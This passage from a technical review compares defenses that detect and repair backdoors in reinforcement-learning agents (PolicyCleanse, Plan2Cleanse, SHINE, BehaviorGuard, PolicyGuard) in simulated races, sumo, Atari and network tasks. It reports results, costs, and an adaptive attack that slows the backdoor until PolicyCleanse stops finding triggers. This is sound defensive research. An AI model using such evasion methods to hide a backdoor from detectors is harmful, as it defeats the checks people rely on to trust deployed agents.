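A humanoid fails if it falls over. For ants, the defender adds up the suspect's rewards during the wait and reverses the sign to get a loss, L. The defender also measures this loss in 500 runs against an opponent that never moves. The searcher has found a trigger if

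L ≥ median + 4·1.4826·MAD,

where the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) come from those 500 runs. This is the outlier test from Neural Cleanse with a higher cut-off. If the suspect normally earns 100 during the wait and the MAD is 5, a trigger has to reduce its earnings to about 70.

A sequence may work from only some starting positions, so the defender repeats the search from many random ones and flags the agent if any search succeeds.

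Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents in each of four settings: a race between ants, a race between humanoids, a game in which one humanoid blocks another, and humanoid sumo. PolicyCleanse classified every agent correctly using 500 random starts. The backdoors included weaker versions that made the victim stand still or move at random instead of losing quickly. A single search succeeded in at least 11.6% of starts for ants and at least 36.6% for humanoids.

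In another test, three starts were enough to detect every backdoor. This result can't hold for the hardest cases, because three independent searches, each with an 11.6% chance of success, would find a trigger only 31% of the time. The search usually found its first trigger within about two and a half hours on one older graphics card.

To repair the agent, the defender takes the games in which it failed and looks for actions at each step that would have led to a higher return. The defender then trains the agent to imitate a mixture of these corrected games and normal ones. This took almost two hours, and the repaired agents won at least 3% more often than agents repaired by an earlier fine-tuning method. The search needs only a simulator and the agent's rewards, but the repair also needs its weights.

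Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an informed attacker can evade the search. In their test, the attacker made the losing policy fail more slowly, checked whether PolicyCleanse still found a trigger, and adjusted the speed until PolicyCleanse found none. This worked in all four settings after 10 to 13 rounds. The evasive backdoors took 14% to 59% more steps to make the victim fail and were at least 19.6% less effective. In every setting except the humanoid race, the victim failed hardly more often than a clean agent. In that race, an attacker could apparently evade detection and still have a useful backdoor.

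### Plan2Cleanse: searching a tree of moves

Plan2Cleanse, the defense by Chen and colleagues, doesn't train a searcher. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method familiar from programs that play Go. Each branch of the tree is a possible move by the opponent. The defender tries a move in a simulator, lets the suspect agent respond, and records the harm to the suspect. The value of a move a in state s is

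Q(s, a) = −R + γ·max Q(s′, a′),

where R is the suspect's reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the follow-up moves tried so far. If a move costs the suspect 1 point, the best follow-up costs it 20 and γ is 0.9, the move's value is 19. Moves in these games are combinations of continuous numbers, so the search can't try them all. Some of the time it picks a move at random, and otherwise it picks one near the best move found so far.

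The table shows how often each method found a trigger from a random start, with up to 1,000 episodes per search. In the mobile-network tests, the agent assigns phones to base stations, and the trigger is a series of signal measurements from a malicious phone.

| Setting | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, ants | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Race, humanoids | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
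| Network, trigger almost always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, trigger works sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse is clearly better than PolicyCleanse except against the easiest network backdoor. PolicyCleanse did better in its original tests, where its detection rate in the humanoid race was about 80% with 3,000 episodes. It can also make up for a low success rate by using more starts.

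Plan2Cleanse defends an agent without changing its weights. If the opponent makes a move close to a known trigger, the defender simulates a few steps ahead for variations on the agent's next action and uses the one with the highest return. In the humanoid race, this raised the agent's win rate against an opponent using the trigger from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for PolicyCleanse's repair. A clean agent won 47.0%, so some of the gain probably comes from planning ahead, which would help any agent. In the ant race, PolicyCleanse's repair did better, with a win rate of 40.3% compared with 31.3% for Plan2Cleanse.

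Each correction in these races took about 2,000 simulated steps. The network agent needed only 50, which took 26 milliseconds. The defender needs a simulator accurate enough to plan with and fast enough to run while the agent is working.

For Atari games, the search looks for a patch instead of a sequence. It divides the screen into 49 squares, covers each in turn, and checks whether the agent changes its action. If covering exactly one square changes the action, that square gets a vote. With the trigger present, the repair then raised the average Pong score from 0.03 to 0.95, where 1 means the agent always won the first point. Against a 5-by-5 patch, the score was only 0.75.

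### SHINE and BehaviorGuard

SHINE (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the trigger for an agent's failures by using complete episodes and explanations of the agent's behavior. It then retrains the agent to ignore the trigger. The method requires access to the weights and a lot of computation.

BehaviorGuard, the defense by Yu and colleagues, ignores the trigger and looks for changes in how the agent chooses its actions. Suppose the agent gives action k a probability of pₖ at the current step, and in clean runs this probability has a mean of μₖ and a standard deviation of σₖ. The drift score is

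½ · Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)².

If an action's probability is normally 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a jump to 0.55 adds 4.5 to the score. The defender judges an agent by combining its average drift with how often it has rare scores, then comparing the result with clean runs.

BehaviorGuard also corrects actions while the agent is playing. After five consecutive drift scores above the 95th percentile for clean runs, it replaces the agent's action half the time with the most common action at the same time step in those runs. The replacement doesn't depend on the current screen. This may work in Atari games that unfold in much the same way each time, but it seems risky in environments that vary more.

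Yu and colleagues compared the defenses over 1,000 games in each setting. The first three numerical columns give average scores, and the last two give win rates.

| Defense | Breakout, no trigger | Breakout, trigger | Space Invaders, trigger | Ant race, no trigger | Ant race, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 445 | 33 | 114 | 49.9% | 18.8% |
| Subspace projection | 212 | 221 | 429 | Not tested | Not tested |
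| Ordinary retraining | 435 | 309 | 752 | 48.9% | 37.4% |
| SHINE | 506 | 571 | 952 | 50.8% | 45.2% |
| BehaviorGuard | 465 | 518 | 783 | 49.4% | 49.7% |

SHINE was best at removing patch triggers, and BehaviorGuard was better in the ant race. Both scored higher in Breakout with the trigger than without it, which removing a backdoor can't explain. SHINE's results may also be hard to repeat. Chen and colleagues ran the official code on Atari games and exchanged emails with SHINE's first author, but could not match the published performance.

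BehaviorGuard did better than SHINE against attacks that hide the usual drop in rewards. On a scale where 0 is the poisoned agent's performance and 1 is the clean level, BehaviorGuard scored 1.09 and SHINE 0.72. For a trigger made of patches that appeared in the screen's four corners one after another, BehaviorGuard scored 0.98 and SHINE 0.88.

Yu and colleagues say that backdoored agents drift even when the trigger is absent. To detect this drift, a defender needs data on how a clean agent behaves, which someone who downloaded only the suspect agent may not have. The drift scores of backdoored agents were more spread out than normal in Breakout but more concentrated in sumo, so BehaviorGuard uses a different version of its test for contests. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the clean data may need updating when the agent meets new opponents, and they have not tested BehaviorGuard against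 an attacker who tries to minimize the drift.

### PolicyGuard: checking each step

*PolicyGuard*, the defense proposed by Guo and Huang (2026), needs only the agent's observations and actions. The defender records 20,000 episodes in a clean environment and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates how uncertain it is. Its uncertainty is low for a combination of observation and action that resembles the recorded ones, and high for an unfamiliar one. In the simplest case, with one recorded example z, the uncertainty about a new step x is

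U(x) = 1 − k(x, z)²,

where k measures their similarity from 0 to 1. A similarity of 0.95 gives an uncertainty of about 0.1, and a similarity of 0.2 gives 0.96. PolicyGuard flags steps with high uncertainty.

The model was built to analyze complete episodes, but a defender has to stop a bad action before the game ends. PolicyGuard therefore attaches the endings of recorded clean episodes to the current game, calculates the uncertainty with each ending, and averages the middle half of the results. It worked best with more than 64 endings.

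Guo and Huang ran tests on three Atari games with patch triggers and on the four contests from PolicyCleanse. They also wrote some backdoors into the agent's program as instructions to switch to a losing policy when the trigger appears. The table gives the average AUROC for individual steps. STRIP overlays other images on the observation, as it does for classifiers.

| Defense | Patch, learned | Patch, programmed | Opponent's moves, learned | Opponent's moves, programmed |
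|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.900 | 0.482 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| PolicyCleanse | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.796 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.878 |

PolicyCleanse probably failed on programmed backdoors because these backdoors respond only to the exact trigger. A learned backdoor may also respond to similar sequences, which help guide the search towards the trigger. Plan2Cleanse might have the same difficulty, but Guo and Huang did not include it.

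An AUROC of 0.86 is less reassuring for classifying individual steps than for classifying whole agents. Against Q-Inception, a recent patch attack, PolicyGuard detected 75% of triggered steps in Pong and wrongly flagged 10% of normal ones. At that rate, a clean episode of 200 steps would produce about 20 false alarms, so a system that stopped at every alarm would hardly be usable.

Guo and Huang also tried to train backdoors whose actions looked familiar to the model. In the two contests they tested, the agent did not learn the backdoor until more than 40% of the training data was poisoned. Above that level, the agent played noticeably worse even when the trigger was absent, and its triggered actions again had high uncertainty.

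### Access and cost

Yu and colleagues reported the times in this table for SHINE, BehaviorGuard and the projection. These times include playing 1,000 games, which takes 14 minutes without a defense.

| Method | What the defender needs | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace projection | Clean observations | 2.2 hours |
| Neuron activations | Activations, clean episodes | Described as minimal |
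| PolicyCleanse | Simulator and rewards; weights for repair | Up to 2.6 hours to find a trigger, about 2 hours for repair |
| Plan2Cleanse | Simulator and rewards, also during use | 46 to 384 steps to find a trigger in the races, up to 2,000 to correct an action |
| SHINE | Weights, complete episodes | 6.8 hours |
| BehaviorGuard | Action probabilities, clean runs | 35 minutes |
| PolicyGuard | Observations and actions, 20,000 clean-environment episodes | Checks about 9% faster than SHINE's |

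### Planted backdoors and ordinary weaknesses

An opponent may also beat an honestly trained agent by finding moves it handles badly. As with natural backdoors in code models, a sequence of moves that makes an agent fail doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor.

Guo and colleagues' best evidence that PolicyCleanse can distinguish backdoors from ordinary weaknesses is that it found no triggers in any of the clean agents. The waiting period helps, because a clean agent should recover once its opponent stops moving. The search would therefore also miss an ordinary weakness that an opponent can exploit only while it keeps moving. That is reasonable for a backdoor detector, but the adaptive attack showed that a slow-acting backdoor can escape detection for much the same reason.

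Most of the recovered sequences were closer to the attacker's than to normal moves, though the difference was less clear in the ant race. In sumo, the backdoored agents often fell over in response to moves nothing like the trigger, including those of an untrained searcher. Guo and colleagues think these agents had adapted too closely to normal opponents. The search can therefore correctly flag a backdoored agent by finding a weakness the attacker didn't intend.

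The same may be true of the ant race in Chen and colleagues' tests, where random moves found a "trigger" from 58.6% of starts. Plan2Cleanse found none in clean agents, so the weakness probably came from the backdoor training. In the humanoid race, the recovered sequences were an average distance of 2.5 from the attacker's, compared with 3.7 for normal moves. But Chen and colleagues did not compare the recovered sequences with moves designed to beat a clean agent, which would better test whether they had found the backdoor itself.

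Their Atari test separates backdoored from clean agents less clearly. For an agent backdoored with a square trigger, the correct part of the screen received 14 votes in 1,000 frames. For a clean agent shown the same kind of trigger, the square with the most votes received 9. Chen and colleagues treat 9 as too few to count, but a cut-off between 9 and 14 leaves little room for error.

BehaviorGuard, PolicyGuard and the neuron-activation detector look for unusual behavior rather than failure. They should not flag a clean agent that loses while playing normally, but they could flag one that reacts strangely to an unfamiliar opponent. The main experiments on these methods don't include clean agents facing opponents trained to beat them, so they don't show how often this would happen. Whether someone planted a failure matters less for SHINE's retraining step and Plan2Cleanse's corrections, since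 either could help an agent avoid the failure in both cases.
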